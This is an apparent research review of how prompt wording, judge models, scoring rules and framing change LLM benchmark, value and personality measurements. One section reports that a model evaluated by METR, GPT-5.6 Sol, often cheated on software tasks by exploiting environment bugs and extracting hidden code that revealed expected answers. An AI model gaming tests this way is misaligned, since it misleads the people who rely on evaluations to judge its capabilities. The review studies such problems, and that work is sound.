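The term 2p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.5, so D is at most 0.5 × (1 − κ). Over all six tests κ was 0.81, so two templates disagreed on at most 9% of questions. On GPQA Diamond κ was 0.67, so the limit is 16%. These rates are modest, and changes from right to wrong partly cancel changes from wrong to right in an average, so Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge could stay within about two points while some of its answers changed.

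On MATH, rankings were as stable under the usual rule-based scorer as under the LLM judge. The rule extracts the final answer from a marked position, simplifies it with algebra software and checks whether it equals the reference. A scorer needs to accept every correct form of an answer, and for mathematics a program can do that without an LLM. But the MATH templates varied less than the others. Several of the 12 use the same words around the question and differ only in their worked examples, so the rule had fewer new answer forms to handle.

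Even in these favourable conditions, the choice of judge affected one result. On ARC-Challenge, the two judges gave nearly the same average accuracy for every model. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was. Most of that model's apparent sensitivity to prompts on this test therefore came from the judge.

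Hua and colleagues make a strong case against comparing option probabilities across templates that ask for different kinds of reply. Their case that models themselves are insensitive to wording is weaker. It holds fairly well for average accuracy on the easier tests, but not for individual questions or for the ranking of similar models on hard tests.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's verdicts may also change when someone rewords its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this for 25 judges, partly in reply to Hua. The judges decided whether a statement was correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, or picked the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses. In one pair of instructions, the first began "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second "Is the following statement accurate?", and both asked for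 yes or no.

Each judge saw each item four times, twice under each wording of the instructions. The team used the repeats to measure how often a judge's judgments changed under identical instructions, and subtracted that noise. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time under different ones, so rewording lowered its agreement by 20.6 points. Across judges, agreement fell by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual correctness, 4.5 for the better response and 3.4 for relevance.

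A loss on all four tasks is not a discovery in itself. If a judge returns verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, the expected loss of agreement is

½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

which is never negative and is zero only if the wording has no effect at all. What matters is the size. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as too small to matter, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Once they allowed for the similarity between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded it.

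Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the team reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most rating changes on the full scale were also by a single point.

Noise can make a judge look less sensitive to rewording than it is. The team ran Haiku again through an agent harness that sent items in batches of 50. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, because agreement was already lower before the rewording. The averages therefore leave out any judge whose self-agreement on a task was below 90%.

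These experiments include no OpenAI judges, and no independent reviewer checked that both instructions in each pair require the same decision. The team also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark because the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have received a perfect score.

The results are compatible with Hua's because the judges had different tasks. Hua's judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it. The *JudgeSense* judges had no reference answer, and "how coherent is this summary?" leaves far more room for interpretation. Evaluators can expect the smaller effect when they use a judge to match answers flexibly, and the larger one when they ask it for a subjective rating.

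Other details of the judge's prompt can also change results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order of the marking criteria, the score labels or the reference answer given to the judge could shift the marks. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool use, reports that minor edits, such as deleting an instruction to start from full marks, moved its measure of judge quality by 1 to 5 percentage points. The size of the effect depended on the combination of judge and tested model, and on hard queries its direction did too, so no single correction would fix it.

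Changing the scorer can affect rankings less than scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, rescored the same candidate solutions with two other judge prompts, one using a scale from 0 to 7 and the other a correct-or-incorrect verdict. The order of the solutions hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9. However, the researchers averaged 64 judge calls per solution, which removes most of the noise in a single call. The judge model also affected how scores were distributed, with Qwen judges placing most solutions near 10 out of 10 and GPT-OSS judges using more of the scale.

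### When the judge changes between two results

Teams edit judge prompts as they find mistakes, and may then compare the new scores with old ones. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026) shows how misleading this comparison can be. ChatGPT scored the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three successive versions of a judge prompt. Under the first, all eight failed for supposedly lacking a required three-section structure, and the average score was 0 out of 10. Under the second and third, none failed on structure, and the averages were 8 and 10.

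Eight outputs from one pairing can't show how often this happens, but they show that editing a judge prompt can move a score across its whole range. Whether a text has three required sections is close to a matter of fact, so reading the eight outputs would settle which version was right. In the same work's main experiment, 34 of 48 outputs failed on structure when the prompt only implied the required format, against 8 of 48 when the prompt stated it explicitly. If that experiment used the first judge prompt, as seems likely, the eight disputed outputs are among the 34. The later versions would then cut the failure rate from 71% to at most 54%, before any rescoring of the other 40.

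The judge model can change too. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn that providers retire old versions and update models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a published evaluation with the same judge. Evidence that a judge agreed with people also doesn't carry over to its successor. Dietz and colleagues recommend regularly rechecking judges against human labels.

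*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, both on general assistant answers and on summaries. This switch changed the product line as well as the version, so a routine update may have a smaller effect. But a developer who saw a gain of this size after a month's work would probably attribute it to that work.

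Li's method for telling a change in the judge from a change in the product uses an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores a few of these at regular intervals while it marks new answers. The anchor answers and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores widens or narrows by more than chance allows, the judge has changed. The method detected the change of judge in all 60 simulated runs with the Gemini replacement. In a second test, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which made the product look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 240 runs on summaries.

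If the anchors and the new answers both show a change at around the same time, the rule is to attribute it to the judge, because a judge that has shifted can't give reliable evidence about the product. A real decline in quality that coincides with a judge update would therefore go unreported until someone recalibrated the judge.

These results are why evaluations should report the scorer's full identity: the judge model, its exact version, its instructions, its scale and the rule that extracts its verdict. "Scored by ChatGPT" is not enough, because it would describe all three of Zhu's results. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, records the judge's identity with the scores of every run, so that when a score moves, its operators can check whether the judge changed.

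A constant correction for each judge won't always work either, because a judge may favour some systems over others. Dietz and colleagues describe judges that prefer text from their own model family. They also used an LLM judge to reorder the results of 60 document-search systems. When the same judge scored the reordered results, it disagreed with human assessors about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, up from about 8% for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

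### Two judges and one set of texts

Measured profiles depend even more on the scorer, because there is often no reference answer. Chetvergov and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3.6 and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how much the judges agreed on valence (favourable or unfavourable), arousal (tense or calm) and dominance (powerful or powerless).

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
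| Correlation between the two judges | 0.954 | 0.418 | 0.573 |
| Average difference between the judges (scale 0 to 1) | 0.047 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Correlation between pairs of human annotators | 0.798 | 0.495 | 0.702 |
| Correlation of Qwen3.6 with the human average | 0.944 | 0.773 | 0.863 |

The judges nearly always agree on whether a text is favourable, but not on how tense it is (arousal) or how powerful its target seems. The human figures come from a separate check in which four people annotated each of 325 texts. They also agreed least about arousal, so part of the problem is that the concept is vague.

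Chetvergov and colleagues note that Qwen agreed better with people on arousal than people did with each other. The comparison favors Qwen because its ratings were compared with the average of four annotators, which is less noisy than any one annotator's ratings. A fifth annotator as reliable as the other four would correlate with that average at about 0.63. Qwen's correlation of 0.773 is still higher, so its arousal ratings are better than its disagreement with GPT-4o-mini suggests. The human check didn't cover GPT-4o-mini, which may be the weaker judge.

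One of the main claims in Chetvergov and colleagues' study is that 41% of texts with neutral valence still had high arousal or an extreme dominance score, which a simple favourable-or-unfavourable rating would miss. They checked this with both judges, using a slightly different definition of "neutral" that left 2,904 texts. Qwen flagged 1,232 of them (42.4%), but only 19 (0.7%) were flagged by both judges.

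We can also calculate GPT-4o-mini's total from the published counts. At least one judge flagged 1,238 texts, so GPT-4o-mini must have flagged 1,238 − 1,232 + 19 = 25. With the same texts and definition, a team that had chosen GPT-4o-mini as its main judge would have reported under 1% instead of 42%.

Most of the disagreement is about dominance. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly all of these texts similar dominance scores, with a standard deviation of 0.046, against 0.213 for Qwen. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the judges interpret dominance when a text is neither favourable nor unfavourable. That may be right, and Qwen's scores may reflect real differences between the texts that GPT-4o-mini's scores miss. Human ratings of a few hundred of these neutral texts would help to show whether they do. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 41% comes from the texts and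 how much from Qwen's scoring.

The same judge can also give very different marks when the question changes. Chetvergov and colleagues asked the judge to rate the tone of each whole response and, separately, its attitude to the named target. The two profiles of the same text were 0.240 apart on average, about the same as the 0.232 between the two judges. Dominance again differed most. For some texts about racism and other prejudices, the distance exceeded 1. Neither profile is a mistake, because a calm, constructive text that condemns racism has a favourable tone overall but a very unfavourable attitude to its target.

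Cheaper scorers can differ even more from the Qwen judge. Profiles from a dictionary that assigns fixed emotional values to individual words were about 0.72 away from the judge's on average. All these figures average the distances between scores for single texts, so they aren't directly comparable with the study's results on role and situation framing, which use distances between average profiles.

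The choice of judge also affects the study's comparisons between models. The team used a Gemma model to judge Qwen's outputs and Qwen to judge the other five models' outputs. This avoids the bias that could come from Qwen scoring its own outputs, but any difference in scores between Qwen and the other models includes a difference between judges.

### Eleven hours or 270

A scoring rule can matter as much as the scorer that applies it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

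GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
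| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model the same credit for finding a bug as for doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

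METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR also believes that the wording of the harness's prompts and of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so changing it could change how many attempts are affected by the scoring rule.

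## Are measured values and personality traits less stable than measured knowledge?

Measured values are, on average, slightly less stable than measured knowledge. In July 2026, researchers applied the same prompt changes to exam questions and to questions about values. The models kept the same answer about 85% of the time on the exam questions and 79% on the value questions. There is more disagreement about what a value or trait score means if a rewording can change it.

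### How a model takes a questionnaire

Psychologists and survey researchers wrote most of these tests for people. The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 short statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", which a person rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer averages the ratings for each of five traits. Some statements, such as "Tends to be quiet", count in reverse, so a rating of x becomes 6 − x. Someone who gives 5 to "Is talkative" and 2 to "Tends to be quiet" scores (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 for extraversion on those two statements. The reversed statements partly correct for a habit of agreeing, since someone who gives 4 to both scores (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the midpoint.

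To test a model, the evaluator inserts each statement into a prompt template. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) told models that they were taking part in a psychological evaluation, listed the five ratings and demanded a single digit. They also included the instruction "If unsure, make your best guess," so a model that would otherwise have qualified its answer at length had to return a number.

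An exam question usually has one option that most texts on the subject support, and training raises the probability the model gives it. Texts on whether the rich pay too much tax support different answers. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to the best option on a chemistry question and 0.03 to the runner-up, and gives 0.48 to "agree" and 0.45 to "disagree" on the tax question. If a rewording doubles the odds of each runner-up against the leader, the chemistry answer still leads by about 16 to 1, but the tax answer changes from "agree" to "disagree".

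Tests of option order on exam questions fit this explanation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) ran 12 multiple-choice tests on 41 open models and rotated the options. More accurate models changed their choice on a smaller share of questions, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) likewise suggests that a model that has learned a task may also become more consistent across wordings of it.

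Training and instructions can also create such a gap between the options, even when no answer is correct. Models may answer some value questions very consistently because training gave them a firm default, yet they change their answers to many hard exam questions. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered questionnaires as characters with a low, moderate or high intensity of a trait. Differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions made up only 6.8% of the variance in their self-reports. The questionnaire statements had no correct answer, but the assigned character determined which rating fit.

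### Exams and value surveys under the same changes

The July 2026 comparison used three objective datasets: MMLU; ARC, a science exam; and CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different cultures. Its three subjective datasets were the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 political propositions; ValueBench, which covers a wide range of values; and the World Values Survey, which social scientists use to interview people around the world. The researchers applied seven kinds of prompt change, from replacing single words to reordering the options, and ran the models at temperature zero.

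They measure the consistency ratio, the share of a question's variants that get the same answer. If a model answers "agree" to eight of ten versions of a statement about taxes and "disagree" to the other two, its ratio is 0.8. The mean ratio was 0.849 on the objective datasets and 0.787 on the subjective ones.

The size of the difference between exams and surveys depends on the model. The table gives a chi-squared statistic for how strongly each model's consistency depended on the kind of change. Each cell shows the lowest and highest values across three datasets.

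| Model family | Objective datasets | Subjective datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 97 to 280 | 757 to 1,147 |
| Llama | 281 to 333 | 1,367 to 1,766 |
| Mistral | 315 to 504 | 1,277 to 2,245 |
| Qwen | 221 to 1,007 | 173 to 588 |

For three of the four model families, every subjective dataset has a higher value than every objective one. The exception is Qwen, whose value is highest on ARC and lowest on the Political Compass. The statistic also grows with the number of questions and variants, so comparing models on the same dataset is safer than comparing datasets. On the Political Compass, Qwen's value was 173, while the other three ranged from 757 to 1,367. The researchers didn't report the models' sizes or exact versions, so Qwen's value may be lower because the model was larger.

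### Letters or content

Consistency was far below average when the options were reordered, at 0.485 on the objective datasets and 0.328 on the subjective ones. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether answers were matched by letter or by content.

If a model picks "agree" every time and the evaluator shuffles four options at random, "agree" keeps its original letter in a quarter of the shuffles. Comparing letters would therefore give this perfectly stable model a ratio of 0.25, and would give 1.00 to a model that answers "A" whatever "A" stands for. Comparing content would give the first model 1.00 and the second 0.25.

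The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model sticks to its original letter on a share w of questions and to its original content on the rest. With four options, comparing letters gives

ratio = w + (1 − w)/4

A ratio of 0.485 then means w = 31%, and 0.328 means w = 10%. The lower figure for value questions would mean that models followed the content more closely there than on the exams under letter matching, but less closely under content matching.

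The exam figure gives a hint about whether the researchers matched answers by content or by letter. A model with average accuracy a over two orders must be right under both at least 2a − 1 of the time, and two right answers always match by content. If the researchers matched by content, a ratio of 0.485 means that average accuracy was at most about 74%. That would be low for ARC, where Gemma-2-9B reached 90% on the harder set in the tests by Hua and colleagues, but unremarkable for a small model on MMLU. Either letter matching or weak models would easily explain the figure.

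Leaving option order out is therefore better. If all seven kinds of change count equally, the other six average 0.910 on the objective datasets and 0.864 on the subjective ones. The gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.6, but value questions still come out less stable.

Other studies did match answers by content, and they found real order effects on questions without a right answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples and then converted those answers back. The mean answer differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The model was a small version of Phi-3, and the paper suggests its size may explain the strong effect.

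Option order can also change a model's responses to individual items while barely changing the overall result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which the right response to an ambiguous question is to abstain. Option position alone made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items, but using one fixed order changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points.

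*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that researchers still disagree about which positions models favour, and recommends rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. A four-option question then needs four versions, rather than the 24 needed to cover every possible order. Rotation suits unrelated options better than rating scales, because a rotated scale can start at "agree" and jump from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which is confusing in itself. Reversing the scale avoids this.

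### The Political Compass, forced and unforced

Much of the current argument goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each proposition, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

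Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63% argued both sides. Only 6% were refusals. Neutrality is a legitimate position on a political question, and a forced-choice prompt can replace a model's usual response with one it would rarely give a user.

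The team then tried increasingly forceful prompts, ending with the threat that "I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Both GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. So a comparison of political scores under any one of these prompts would leave out different answers for different models.

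For the two most compliant models, the team tried ten near-identical wordings of the question that introduced each proposition and changed nothing else. The table shows one pair of results for each model. Each axis runs from −10 to 10, and negative scores are left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Question asks for | Economic | Social | Distance between the two |
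| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 | |
| Mistral 7B | how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 | |
| GPT-3.5 | to "state your opinion" | −3.2 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 1.7 points on a 20-point axis. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift of 117% to the left, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero point is set by convention. They also note that the movement exceeds the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. That comparison partly reflects the test, which must have placed the two men less than three points apart.

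GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, but their answers to individual propositions were less consistent. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Rewording the prompt would not have changed a claim such as "this model leans left on the test", but it often would have changed a claim about the model's exact position or its view on one issue.

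In the last experiment, the models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same propositions, with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The scorer explains very little of this difference, because GPT-4's labels matched human labels in 99% to 100% of a sample of 200.

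The models' answers moved only from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the format encourages one response, either agreement in the multiple-choice version or disagreement in the written one. If their opinions varied at random, some answers should have moved the other way. Similarly, an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review found that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when researchers negated the propositions. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will agree with both a proposition and its negation, and the two answers pull its score towards the middle. A test with equal numbers of propositions and negations can reduce this bias, but more rewordings of the same propositions can't remove it.

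### Later tests of opinions

Later work mostly confirms the effect of wording. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that decoding settings probably have little effect on the scores, while prompt wording and fine-tuning have a large one. The fine-tuning result raises doubts about the test, because the researchers expected training data with little political content to have no effect. They found the same pattern on a second political questionnaire.

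*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass for comparing many models. It cites evidence from David Rozado that models lean in the same direction on different political tests, but limits its own claims to positions on the Compass. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instead uses politicians' social media posts and asks about each one in seven ways. Five are direct questions, for example about agreement or support, and the other two have the model write a reply or a comment. This lets researchers check whether a model's stated stance matches what it writes.

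How unstable values appear also depends on how changes are counted. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked models 249 questions from the World Values Survey under eight prompts. Answers differed at least once on 56.3% of the questions, but six or more prompts produced the same answer on 68.1%. For 95.5% of questions, over half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. That last test is easy to pass, because "agree" and its neighbours cover three of the four points on a four-point scale. Still, a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" is a smaller change than a move to "disagree", and a measure that only checks for exact matches counts them equally.

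Coarser scales don't solve this. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human survey respondents. The match was much worse on two-point scales, but scales with four or more points gave similar results to each other.

### One questionnaire in 250 orders

Tosato and colleagues ran the largest of these personality experiments, PERSIST, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They combined the Big Five Inventory with the Short Dark Triad, 27 statements that measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They shuffled the statements into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. The abstract mentions 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models used only in the reasoning experiment. They tested the effects of paraphrasing and conversation history on 23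 models.

The study's main measure is the standard deviation of a model's ratings of one statement across runs. It stayed above 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. The study lists three models of known size that are this large: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. For example, a model that rates "Is a reliable worker" 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

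Independent changes in individual answers partly cancel in a trait score, as they do in an exam average. With about nine statements per Big Five trait, a typical change of 0.3 per statement would shrink to 0.3/√9 = 0.1 in the trait score. It would shrink less if an earlier answer shifts several later ones in the same direction.

Tosato and colleagues warn that ratings two or three standard deviations from the mean could show up as sudden changes in behaviour. If the standard deviation is 0.3, three standard deviations are 0.9 of a point, less than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Their data on smaller models, whose ratings varied more, support the warning better than their data on the largest ones.

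The shuffling experiment also tests the effect of conversation history. The models rated the statements one at a time, with the earlier statements and ratings still in the prompt. Without that history, a new order would leave every prompt unchanged, and the ratings should hardly move at temperature zero. The variation therefore comes from the history. People's answers can also depend on what an interviewer asked just before.

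Larger models gave more consistent ratings but also more flattering ones, with higher scores on traits such as agreeableness and lower scores on neuroticism and the dark traits. Tosato and colleagues caution that some of the added consistency may therefore be a ceiling effect. Paraphrasing increased variability more than shuffling did in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones.

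Letting models reason before they answered made their ratings less consistent. The team ran this experiment at temperature 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. A model that answers directly samples only a digit, while a reasoning model first samples hundreds of words, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Once the reasoning reaches a rating, the digit is almost certain. This would explain why the models were usually more confident in each digit when they reasoned, even though the digits varied more from run to run. Some of the extra variation may therefore be sampling noise rather than sensitivity to question order.

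Keeping the conversation history made the 19 smaller models less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. The paper gives p < 0.001 for the larger group. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on four models can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so the test must have treated individual statements as the data points. The result shows that the effect held across statements for these four models, but it is weak evidence about other large models.

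The ratings might vary because many of the statements make no sense for software. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* tests this by adapting the statements, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much with the adapted statements as with the originals. The adapted statements have not been formally validated, but the result makes it less likely that odd wording caused most of the variation.

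### Is there a trait to measure?

Tosato and colleagues suspect that models may have no stable traits. A model trained on texts by many different people could simulate many personalities, and each prompt would then bring out a different mixture. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compares repeated measurements of models with those of people and reaches a similar view, calling the models' personality "distributed" rather than fixed.

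Comparisons with people generally support the view that measured values and personality traits are less stable than measured knowledge. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) changed survey questions in ways that don't affect people's answers, and the answers of all nine models tested shifted significantly. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play sets of characters in conversations on different topics. For every model tested, the characters' ranking on each value was less stable across topics than real people's ranking is over time. These are mostly older models, though, and the second result concerns assigned characters rather than a model's default answers.

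The other view is that a trait exists but one prompt measures it badly, so an evaluator needs many prompts. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Serapio-García and colleagues, who instructed models to show a given level of a trait and then recovered that level with a questionnaire. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports a reproducible baseline personality over five trials under neutral conditions. Those trials repeated one condition, so they don't show that the result would hold if the prompt were reworded. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, cites evidence that larger models within the same family give more reliable results.

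Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested gave the same opinion on some propositions however they were asked, while on others their answers looked like draws from a wide distribution. They expect that more thorough training could make future models more stable. On this account, researchers should check whether a trait exists separately for each model and topic.

To test whether models differ in some lasting way, evaluators can split the prompts at random into two halves and rank a set of models on each half. The two rankings should agree if the differences are lasting, but not if each prompt produces its own arbitrary profile. This is a better test than checking whether the average over many prompts is stable, because the average of many coin tosses is stable too. The halves should also differ in format, since two sets of agree-or-disagree questions could produce matching rankings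 just by measuring how readily each model agrees.

The trait should also predict something outside the questionnaire, such as the stance a model takes when a user asks for an essay. Röttger and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their free-text experiment, and both models failed it on about a third of the propositions. Repeating the experiment on current models, with balanced propositions and many prompts in each format, would be more informative than another count of how often ratings change.

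Some researchers look for traits inside the model instead. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes trait scores from a model's internal activations, the numbers it passes between layers. These scores varied less across ten sets of prompts than questionnaire scores did, for all three models tested. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found trait-related internal features that still responded to the texts after another model had thoroughly paraphrased them.

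This is some evidence for a lasting internal basis, but low variation alone doesn't make a measurement valid. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives the same reading every time. To be valid, the internal score would need to predict behaviour on new tasks better than an average of questionnaire scores does, and changing the internal feature should change that behaviour in the expected direction. A model could also have internal features for extraversion because it has learned the concept, which lets it portray both shy and outgoing characters.

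## How far do role and situation framing move a profile?

Changing the situation described in a prompt can move a profile a long way. In the VIBE study, it shifted the average profile by 0.342, on scales from 0 to 1, while changing the language of the instructions shifted it by only 0.028. Chetvergov and colleagues also claim that the kind of framing explains 14 times as much variance as the choice of model. But they analysed variance in how far profiles move, so the figure doesn't show that different models describe people and countries alike.

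### Five kinds of framing

Chetvergov and colleagues had six models with 8 to 35 billion parameters write about 2,613 targets, including people, countries and religions. One judge model, Qwen3.6, rated each text for valence, arousal and dominance, which gave 342,779 scored texts. The researchers then averaged the ratings under each condition and measured the distance between the averages for each pair of conditions of the same kind.

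| What changed | Scored texts | Mean distance | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | 78,390 | 0.342 | 0.632 |
| Task type | 31,344 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Number of role-play turns | 63,489 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| Dialogue topic | 78,390 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Language of the instructions | 91,166 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Six models and 2,613 targets make 15,678 combinations. The situation row has exactly five times that many texts, which implies five situations and ten pairs. The task-type row has about twice as many texts as combinations, so it probably compares just two tasks. That would explain why its mean and maximum are equal. A different pair of tasks could give a very different distance.

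The role-play row is about how long the role-play lasts. Chetvergov and colleagues leave comparisons between personas to later work, so an evaluator can't use 0.085 to estimate how far a profile would move if a model played a diplomat instead of a journalist.

The small distances for topic and language are probably not due to chance. Ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the average of 15,678 independent ratings has a standard error of at most 0.5/√15,678 = 0.004. But the judge, Qwen, may have caused part of the language effect. The models replied in the language of the instructions, so Qwen rated texts in seven languages, and no native speakers checked its ratings.

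The language results also depend on the reference condition. Averaging the distances between all 21 pairs of languages gives the published drift of 0.028. Taking English as the reference and averaging only its distances from the six other languages gives 0.045, about 60% more, because English is further from the other languages than most of them are from each other. Chetvergov and colleagues describe arousal and dominance as nearly constant across languages, but in all six other languages dominance fell further below its English level than valence did.

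### Large shifts on single targets

Each distance in the table compares averages over thousands of texts, so opposite shifts on different targets cancel. Write δᵢ for the shift in the profile of target i between two conditions. Then

‖(1/n) Σ δᵢ‖ ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖δᵢ‖

The left side is the distance between the two average profiles, and the right side is the average distance that single profiles move. If one politician's valence rises by 0.4 and another's falls by 0.4, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.4. The distances in the table are therefore lower limits on the average distance that single profiles move.

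The most extreme published case is Gemma 4 writing about Ayrton Senna, the Brazilian racing driver.

| Situation | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Anger-hostile" | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "Breaking-news" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Chetvergov and colleagues give the distance as 1.414. From the scores in the table, it should be

√(1.00² + 0.80² + 1.00²) = √2.64 = 1.62

The published figure is what the formula gives when arousal is left out. The distance for a second case, Gemma 4 on the activist Malala Yousafzai, is also too low, at 1.069 instead of 1.27, but leaving out arousal doesn't explain this error. Either the profiles or the distances contain mistakes. With either Senna figure, the profile moved most of the way across the scales, since the largest possible distance is √3, or about 1.73.

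Both extreme cases come from Gemma 4, which Chetvergov and colleagues call the most stable of the six models. A model with a low average can therefore still reverse completely on one person.

At the other extreme, Qwen's profile of Kemetism, a modern revival of ancient Egyptian religion, was identical under two dialogue topics. Noticeably different texts can get the same profile, though, because the judge often reused a few round values. In the study's main test, about 40% of all valence scores were exactly 0.5.

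The study's most striking language example compares two different models as well as two prompt languages, so the difference can't be attributed to language alone. Ministral, prompted in English, described Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning German physicist who supported the Nazis, with a valence of 0.10. YandexGPT, prompted in Russian, described him with a valence of 1.00. Chetvergov and colleagues report that the English descriptions focused on his involvement with the Nazis, while the Russian ones focused on his physics.

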